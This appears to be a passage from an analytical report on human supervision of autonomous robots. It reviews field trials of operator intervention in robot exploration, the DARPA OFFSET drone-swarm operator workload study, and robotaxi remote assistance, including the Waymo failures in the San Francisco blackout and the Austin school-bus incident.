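In Mission 6, an obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots covered little new ground beyond it, partly because it was hard to get through. The operator said that one robot got through but then stopped exploring because its software had not generated a task on the far side. He thought that driving it a little further by hand or placing a couple of waypoints would have got it exploring again. In Mission 5, on the same course, he had been free to do such things, and the team found seven of the nine objects missed in Mission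 6.

But Mission 8 also used this course without intervention, and the robots found 14 objects in time. The two missions without intervention differed from each other by as much as the most lopsided pair in the experiment. There were too few runs to estimate how often the robots would get stuck on such a course. If they rarely get stuck, an operator adds little to most missions and a lot to the occasional bad one.

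Other useful interventions were also small. An operator drove slow robots clear of nearby obstacles for a few seconds, or marked an area as important so that the robots didn't explore every minor corner first. In Mission 9 the operator sent two robots the same way, then turned one back to the tunnel, part of which might otherwise have gone unexplored. Once one robot had searched a playground with dangerous terrain, he kept the others out. He found choosing which robot to send where the hardest decision. The four-legged Spots suited the tunnel, which had many side branches.

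In the missions with intervention, the operator could also correct the position or label of a detected object before reporting it. He believed that at least one point in Mission 1 depended on such a correction. The other condition did not allow corrections, so part of the 11-object gain may come from better reports rather than from how he moved the robots.

In Missions 11 and 12 both teams found all 16 objects, and the team without intervention detected its last one nearly four minutes sooner. The operator who watched that team said he had seen few opportunities to speed the robots up. Intervention saved time in Missions 1 and 2, where both teams found 15 objects. The saving is 11 and a half minutes according to the paper's text, but just under nine according to the detection times in its tables.

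### Slower to report what the robots saw

Robots directed by an operator detected their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, 38 seconds sooner than robots on their own. The operator then took longer to deal with the object.

| Average delay | With intervention | Without |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to the operator's review | 1:43 | 1:08 |
| From review to the scored report | 1:41 | 0:31 |

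In Mission 1, a robot took only 43 seconds to detect the mannequin that represented a survivor. The operator first looked at the picture ten minutes later and reported the mannequin at 13:50. In Mission 2, without intervention, a robot took more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, but the operator reported it at 7:44.

That was the most extreme case. The tables give complete times for the survivor in four of the six pairs. In those pairs, the robots detected the survivor almost two minutes earlier on average with intervention, but the operator reported it about a minute later. In a real search, a rescue party could set out only after the report.

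Part of the delay arose because nobody had told the operators to report as fast as possible. The order of the missions may also have exaggerated the difference. Each operator did the mission with intervention first, so he had already seen the same objects in the same places when he began the next one, which should have made the pictures quicker to judge. Divided attention is also a likely cause. One operator said that as soon as he picked up the joystick, he couldn't do anything else. In Mission 7, which involved a lot of manual driving, a robot detected a drill just before the 12-minute mark and the operator reported it after 27 minutes.

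Watching the robots can also distract the operator. The operator of Mission 12, who was not allowed to direct anything, said he had submitted some reports late because he was watching "robots doing cool things".

### How much driving the operators did

Robinson and colleagues give two figures for teleoperation in the missions with intervention. One is an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, which they call 7.6% of mission time. The other is 1.25%, which they list alongside 70% for directed autonomy and 12% for full autonomy.

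The two percentages probably have different denominators. Driving one of three robots for 2 minutes 3 seconds takes up 6.8% of a half-hour mission but only 2.3% of the robots' combined time. The list of modes makes sense as a share of robot time, because each robot has its own mode at any moment. Different denominators don't fully explain the discrepancy, though. Across the six missions, 1.25% of robot time would be 71 seconds of driving per mission, and 2 minutes 3 seconds is slightly less than 7.6% of half an hour. Whichever figure is right, the operators drove by hand for an average of between one and a little over two minutes per mission, and in at least one mission they didn't drive at all.

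### Safety stops and recovery

Robinson and colleagues count three safety events without intervention: one all-terrain vehicle caught on equipment, another pulled at temporary fencing, and a Spot fell. They count two with intervention: a Spot fell into a ditch, and an observer stopped another Spot on a steep ramp before it could fall.

There were two stops with intervention and three without, and a difference of one event is almost no evidence about safety. The paper converts these counts into one stop per 563 minutes of robot time with intervention and one per 371 minutes without, a reduction of 34%. Both intervals are about twice as long as they should be, apparently because the robot time of both conditions together was divided by the stops in one. Each condition consisted of 19 half-hour robot runs, or 570 minutes, so the intervals should be at most 285 minutes with intervention and 190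 without.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a safety event. In Mission 8, a Spot entered a staging area that staff had meant to close off and walked onto another Spot. An observer stopped it, and Robinson and colleagues excluded the event as a fault in the course. That is reasonable when evaluating the robot, but a disaster site will also have doors left open by mistake.

Robinson and colleagues conclude, as they had predicted, that robots recover faster from errors with an operator's help, but they give no recovery times. They list how long each robot stayed stopped, but a robot stopped for safety had to remain so until the mission ended, so the length of the stop shows only how early the accident happened. The interviews support the conclusion better, since operators described freeing slow or stuck robots within seconds.

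### What the operators learned by watching

After each mission the operator gave a ten-minute interview. Both operators said that watching the robots alone had made them trust the robots more and want to intervene less. In Mission 8 one of them expected the robots to run out of time because of the paths they had chosen, but they did not. He also recalled an earlier run in a cave where the operators lost confidence in the software and took over, and the robots rolled over and broke.

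Even after a hundred runs of practice, an operator's decision to intervene can depend on how he feels as well as on what the robot needs. One operator said that he had wanted to intervene more in Mission 5, possibly because the course was harder, or because trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before. He described watching without being able to help as less stressful but more frustrating.

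Their situation awareness had gaps that experience did not close. If a motor failed, the operator could not tell until he checked that robot and saw that it hadn't moved, so he asked for an alert. From the base, an operator also could not always tell when gaps in the rocks were wide enough to trap a robot's foot, so he couldn't protect the robot from them. After Mission 9, he said that no robot had been in danger as far as he knew.

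The robots' choices could also be hard to understand. The exploration software was not designed for open ground, where it detected huge unexplored areas and kept sending the robot to explore them while part of the tunnel remained unsearched. An operator who knew this could redirect the robot, but one who only saw it driving around outdoors might have assumed there was a good reason.

### What the design can and can't show

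A person confirmed the finds in both conditions, so the experiment tests only whether it helps to let an expert direct the robots, not how the robots would perform without an operator.

The robots without intervention also had help from radio relays, which staff put out before each mission because placing them normally requires an operator's decision. Robots exploring an unfamiliar tunnel alone would not have had these relays, so the difference between the conditions might have been larger. On the other hand, reliable radio made it easier for the operator to drive robots by hand than it would be in a real tunnel.

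The fixed order is a weakness, though it probably doesn't explain the extra objects. Familiarity with the course would have helped an operator confirm finds in the later mission, which was run without intervention. Battery wear or accumulated damage could have had the opposite effect. Swapping the order for half of the pairs would have separated these effects from the effect of intervention without adding missions.

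One operator said he didn't concentrate much on danger to the robots because he knew a safety observer was watching each of them. Without those observers, an operator would have had to watch for danger too, leaving less attention for the search. Both operators were also experts in this system. The simulated tunnel study found that novices intervene earlier and with less benefit, so a beginner might have improved less on the robots' performance without supervision, or not at all.

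### OFFSET: one operator and a swarm

The other large body of field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA program on robot swarms for urban military operations that ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the operators of CCAST, a swarm of small drones and ground vehicles costing about $750 to $3,900 each. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), they conclude that one person can.

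The vehicles had to search a mock town and find and secure a high-value target. Printed tags stood for people, bombs and pieces of intelligence, and some could "neutralize" a vehicle by radio. A neutralized vehicle couldn't continue its task until a simulated medic revived it.

The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model, with no direct view of the vehicles. The operator gave commands as tactics, such as surveilling a building or surrounding an area, and could name particular vehicles or a group, or let software called the dispatcher choose. To inspect the outside of a building, for example, the dispatcher would look for nearby drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the operator to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

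The team also prepared a mission plan beforehand, with many tactics grouped into phases. The operator could start a whole phase with one action, so dozens of vehicles could launch at once. After that the vehicles did a great deal without help:

- They planned their own routes and tried to avoid obstacles.
- A drone with a low battery could swap with another, which continued its task.
- Drones flew back to the launch area when they finished or were neutralized.
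- Neutralized ground vehicles drove to the medic if the swarm had found one.

Launching so many vehicles together caused traffic jams. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams, 2023) describes how the exercises packed more and more vehicles into a limited launch zone, where satellite positioning errors made the spacing between them uncertain. The team used simulations before the final exercise to reduce congestion. A blocked vehicle first tried to find its own way out. If that failed, the operator could nudge it, which made a drone climb and then plan a new route.

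Operators usually waited for the vehicles to clear blockages in the launch area on their own. On 16 November, with invited visitors watching, the operator intervened much sooner to get the swarm moving, and the estimated workload rose sharply. The data don't show whether this cleared the area faster than waiting would have.

### Measuring an operator's workload in the field

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from sensors every five seconds rather than relying only on a questionnaire. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software used the readings to score different kinds of workload, then combined the scores into a total. A total of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

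Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) reached that level, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The paper gives 3.19% because it divides by the number of estimates below the threshold instead of the total. IEEE Spectrum rounded the figure to 3%.

During the 35 minutes of the visitors' demonstration, a busy period, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 3% overall. The overall figure includes quiet periods when the radio network was down and few or no vehicles were moving, so the share during actual operation was probably higher.

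The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed value for visual workload, taken from a model of an earlier task with a simulated aircraft. A fixed value can't rise when the display fills up with vehicles, and one of the two operators considered vision the largest part of the work. The noise meter also kept failing, so they replaced the bad readings with random values around the average.

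Stress, by contrast, raised the estimates. At the start of the visitors' demonstration, the software rated the operator's physical workload as overload, although the operator wasn't active enough to justify that. A racing heart was the more likely cause. The operators also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, averaging 33 out of 100, compared with about 47 from the sensors. But the only rating due during a period of high workload on 17 November was missed because everyone was distracted. A method that relies on interrupting the operator tends to lose data when workload is high, which is when the data is most needed.

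### Failures were harder than numbers

The longest spell of overload in the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on 17 November. At the time, the radio network kept failing, the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles, and the operator was trying to issue commands that did not go through. Later in the same shift, when more than 100 simulated vehicles had tasks, the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

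Simulated vehicles are easier to supervise because they can't block each other and always carry out their commands. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of vehicles was not the main problem. The longest overload on the day of the visitors' demonstration lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, while the operator was trying to work out how many vehicles were active, how many were neutralized and how many drones needed new batteries. A clearer status display might have helped the operator more than a smaller swarm would have.

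Specifying individual vehicles also added to the operator's work. It gave more control but took longer than letting the dispatcher choose. On 18 November, two operators shared the swarm, and some real vehicles were back in radio contact but had to stay on the ground. Both found it stressful to select simulated vehicles without accidentally launching a real one.

### Who else was helping

In most shifts, the operator was the only person commanding the swarm, but several others were needed to keep it running. They swapped the drones' batteries, watched for hazards, ran the dispatcher and walked through the launch area with a device that revived neutralized drones. Another team member sometimes told the operator which tactics to issue. This advice matters most for the claim about a single person supervising the swarm, because deciding what the swarm should do next is a large part of supervising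 it.

On 16 November the operator deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total for the shift reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. Far fewer were active at most moments because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and many vehicles were neutralized early. The shift is good evidence that one trained person can launch and redirect a swarm drawn from about a hundred vehicles, but it doesn't show that one person can keep track of a hundred real robots at once.

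Both operators had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so newcomers might find the same swarm much harder to control. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 account of another OFFSET system, examines whether one operator can command more than 150 vehicles, also relying on the exercise at Fort Campbell.

Adams and colleagues measured the operators' workload, but not how much each intervention improved the mission. Their results can't show whether the swarm would have done as well if the operator had started the prepared plan and not intervened. The CCAST team could test this by running the same plan twice, once allowing the operator to issue new tactics and once allowing the operator only to start each phase and stop vehicles in an emergency.

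## Robot fleets in service and their failures

Much of what the public knows about how people supervise working robots comes from driverless taxis, or robotaxis. The companies that run them use remote assistance, in which a vehicle in an unclear situation sends a question to a person in an office, who answers it or suggests a route but does not normally drive. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, has more than 3,000 robotaxis. Unlike the operators in the tunnel and swarm trials, its assistants do not watch any particular vehicle or group, according to the company. Requests from the whole fleet go to a shared pool, and software matches each one with a free assistant who has the right training.

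In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. All seven replied: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks. Their letters are detailed, but they are the companies' own accounts, written to a critic.

### How a vehicle asks for help

Motional's letter describes a typical request. A vehicle meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area. The vehicle then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if its software finds it safe.

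Requests from Waymo's vehicles range from checking whether a cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. Many are precautionary, since a vehicle may send one even when it could confidently proceed. According to Waymo's letter, the vehicle resolves the "vast majority" of its requests itself before anyone answers. It can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one example, a vehicle delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

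Tesla gives its staff the most control. As a last resort, they may remotely drive a stopped vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour rather than wait for someone to come and move it. Waymo has a narrower tool, which lets an assistant prompt a vehicle stranded on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of its 17 February letter to Markey, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

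Remote assistance is not meant to prevent a collision that is seconds away, but remote staff may have more to do afterwards. When a Waymo vehicle and a student pedestrian collided in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The student reported minor injuries.

### Milliseconds and minutes

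Part of the time a vehicle waits for help is latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, gives average one-way latencies from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work.

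Markey's office treats these differences as a serious safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research has set a limit for remote assistance. Another tenth of a second of delay makes very little difference when a vehicle is stopped and waiting for an answer.

The other part is the time a person takes to become free, understand the scene and reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average but gives no worst case. An average over millions of miles can stay at a few seconds even if vehicles in one city wait many minutes on one evening.

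Companies say their vehicles can manage if help does not come. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway, for instance, and Waymo's vehicles look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. However, a fallback for lost connections may not apply when the connection is good but the remote assistant is busy.

### How many vehicles each person covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo also gives both numbers in its letter to Markey, but says there that the ratio of staff to vehicles is confidential.

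Figures for two Chinese companies come from Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish news article based on a newsletter's account of the companies' earnings calls.

| Fleet | Vehicles per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | Fleet divided by staff on duty, February 2026 |
| WeRide | 40 | Company figure for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Reported in 2026 |
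| Pony AI | 20 | Reported in 2026 |

The gap between WeRide's overall and Saudi figures suggests that the ratio depends heavily on where the vehicles drive or how new the service is. The ratios are also poor measures of fan-out. Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include any that are parked or charging, and its 70 assistants include people who aren't certified for every kind of request.

Waymo's remote assistants can give each trip at most 1 minute 46 seconds of attention, or about 11 seconds per mile. This assumes 70 people on duty around the clock, who provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and about 400,000 paid trips a week. The true figure must be lower, because those hours include breaks, idle time and checks on empty vehicles. The assistants therefore can't be secretly driving the cars, but they could be answering a question or two on every trip.

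No US federal standard governs remote assistance, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Aviation rules for small drones were stricter from the start. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules, known as Part 107, allow a pilot only one aircraft at a time unless the agency grants a waiver, and the applicant has to show that the operation would be safe. The pilot must also be able to direct the aircraft, which is more control than most robotaxi companies give their remote assistants. The difference is partly practical, because a robotaxi that needs help can usually stop where it is, while a drone has to stay in the air until it has somewhere to land.

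### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer.

Two filings to California's public utilities regulator make it possible to reconstruct the day. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also covers the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

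| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo vehicle delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about a vehicle blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold | SFMTA |
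| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives most of its reports about driverless vehicles | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some vehicles must have stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, was counting stops rather than vehicles when it later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. In over 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in at least 63 cases.

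Waymo's count of stops includes vehicles held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers as well as by dark traffic signals, and the company has not published a breakdown. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company refused to give any numbers at a hearing on 9 January. Waymo released these figures three weeks later.

A rough calculation shows why the timing of the requests mattered more than their number. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had produced a request that took 30 seconds to answer, the requests would have required about 58 hours of work. About five people could have handled them if they were spread evenly over 11 hours, but 58 people would have been needed if they all came within one hour. That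 is most of the staff Waymo had on duty worldwide in February. The simple queue model does not account for such bursts.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing them in a particular order. Answering requests one vehicle at a time makes this difficult, because an assistant could tell a car to proceed while the car in front of it was still waiting for an answer.

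Emergency dispatchers who telephoned Waymo also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, which was supposed to help when a vehicle was stuck. The calls lasted 2 hours 36 minutes in total, and one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

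### Where the fault lay, and what Waymo changed

The San Francisco failure was mainly due to Waymo's policy on requests and the delay in answering them. The vehicles requested confirmation before doing something they could usually do without help, and they were designed to wait for an answer however long it took. Waymo has said it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. The rule worked for a small fleet but became hazardous when hundreds of vehicles followed it during the same blackout.

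The blocked emergency vehicles and the long calls are well documented in city dispatch records. Waymo attributes the obstruction to the backlog, which probably explains much of it. But the vehicle at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge Waymo describes, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move vehicles themselves, while the city documented at least four and thinks there were more.

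The city's records are also incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. Staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 reports describe Waymo vehicles blocking public transport, in one case delaying a transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. The company told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long disabled vehicles had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

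Cutting requests makes another backlog less likely, but it also removes a human check, so there may no longer be an assistant to stop a vehicle that misjudges a dark junction. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants used to say no, which Waymo has not published.

Another approach is to reduce the number of vehicles when staff become too busy. Zoox says it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. The reduction would have to happen early. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge began, and most of the city's reports came after that, because ending the rides did not move the vehicles already stuck.

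The blackout also followed an earlier warning. The city says that during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

### Austin: a quick answer that was wrong

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video evidence, describes what happened next.

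While the Waymo vehicle stood still, three cars drove past the bus. The vehicle sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed. Nobody was hurt.

In this case the request was sensible, but the assistant answered it incorrectly. The vehicle had already correctly stopped, so it would have been safer if nobody had replied until the bus left. The NTSB has established what the assistant answered, but as of 3 March it had not determined the probable cause, and nobody has publicly explained the assistant's error.

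Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US driver's licence or was looking at outdated images. A missing US licence is unlikely to explain the mistake, because it was made in Michigan and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines. Ordinary latency is not a convincing explanation either, because the vehicle had been standing in front of the bus while several cars went by, and an image a fraction of a second old would have shown almost the same scene.

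The way assistants work may have contributed. An assistant who answers questions from a whole fleet comes to each scene without having seen what led up to it, which is an extreme form of the out-of-the-loop problem. Waymo also measures its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests. If the assistant saw other drivers passing the bus, that could have suggested that the bus's signals were off. These possible explanations are not official findings.

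The case also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that a vehicle will reject unsafe advice. A vehicle can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. Rejecting a wrong answer to a factual question is much harder, because the vehicle sent the question when its own software was uncertain. Once the software registered the signals as off, driving past the bus appeared legal, and the way ahead was clear. Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim. More narrowly, it shows that the vehicle's own checks did not catch a mistake about what a situation meant, but not that a vehicle would follow advice to drive into an obstacle its sensors had detected.

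A wrong "yes" to a question like this one keeps an empty car waiting until the bus leaves, while a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a vehicle passes a school bus. If each was wrong once in 200 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. But they would be looking at the same pictures, so they would often be wrong together. A simpler rule would be for the vehicle to stay put until the bus moves off or the vehicle itself detects that the stop arms are in.

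Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update meant to fix how they behave around school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The January incident came a month after the recall, and another followed on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB then began investigating one from 25 March. Waymo's letter to Markey says that assistants who make mistakes immediately lose their certification and have to retrain, but retraining one person would not change how the question is presented or how much weight the vehicle gives to the answer.

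### The interventions nobody publishes

The failures in San Francisco and Austin are on record because they happened in public. If the remote assistant in Austin had correctly answered "yes", the car would have waited, and nobody outside Waymo would have heard about it. The published cases therefore overrepresent remote assistance's failures, and they can't show whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

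All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. An earlier report, City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), noted that Cruise, then another robotaxi company in the city, did not disclose how long its unexpected stops lasted. City records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours.

The figures that companies do release can be hard to interpret. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares, so the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. Waymo says that its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. Remote assistance was available throughout, so the figure reflects the vehicles and the staff together. No comparable fleet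 drives the same streets without assistants, so the effect of the assistance can't be isolated by comparing fleets.

Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, and says the audit confirmed that its practices follow the industry's guidelines on remote assistance. The audit does not fill this gap, because an assistant can still misread a school bus at a company that follows those guidelines closely.

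Comparing Waymo's vehicles with human drivers also requires better data than incident reports provide. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin during the same stop. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered and how often each group passed them.

In a third kind of failure, the vehicle doesn't detect a problem, so there is no help request to examine. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its vehicles had entered work zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reported that the department called this an imminent hazard to public safety and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. The company described the pause as temporary (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). Investigators would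 need to establish whether the vehicles had requested help before they drove in, because more assistants or faster answers would have made no difference if they hadn't.

Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and how much latency is acceptable, and would require companies to report on their operations. Of these measures, the reporting requirement would be the most useful for judging whether remote assistance works, especially if it covered the number of requests, the longest waits and the share of wrong answers.

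Companies could also measure the benefit of their assistants without withholding help from any vehicle. Waymo's vehicles settle most of their questions before an assistant replies. The company could have assistants answer a random sample of those questions anyway, after the vehicle had moved on, and have reviewers judge the cases where the two disagreed. This value-of-intervention test on real traffic would not cover the hardest questions, which the vehicles can't settle by themselves, but it would give a first estimate of how often a person's answer is better than the vehicle's.
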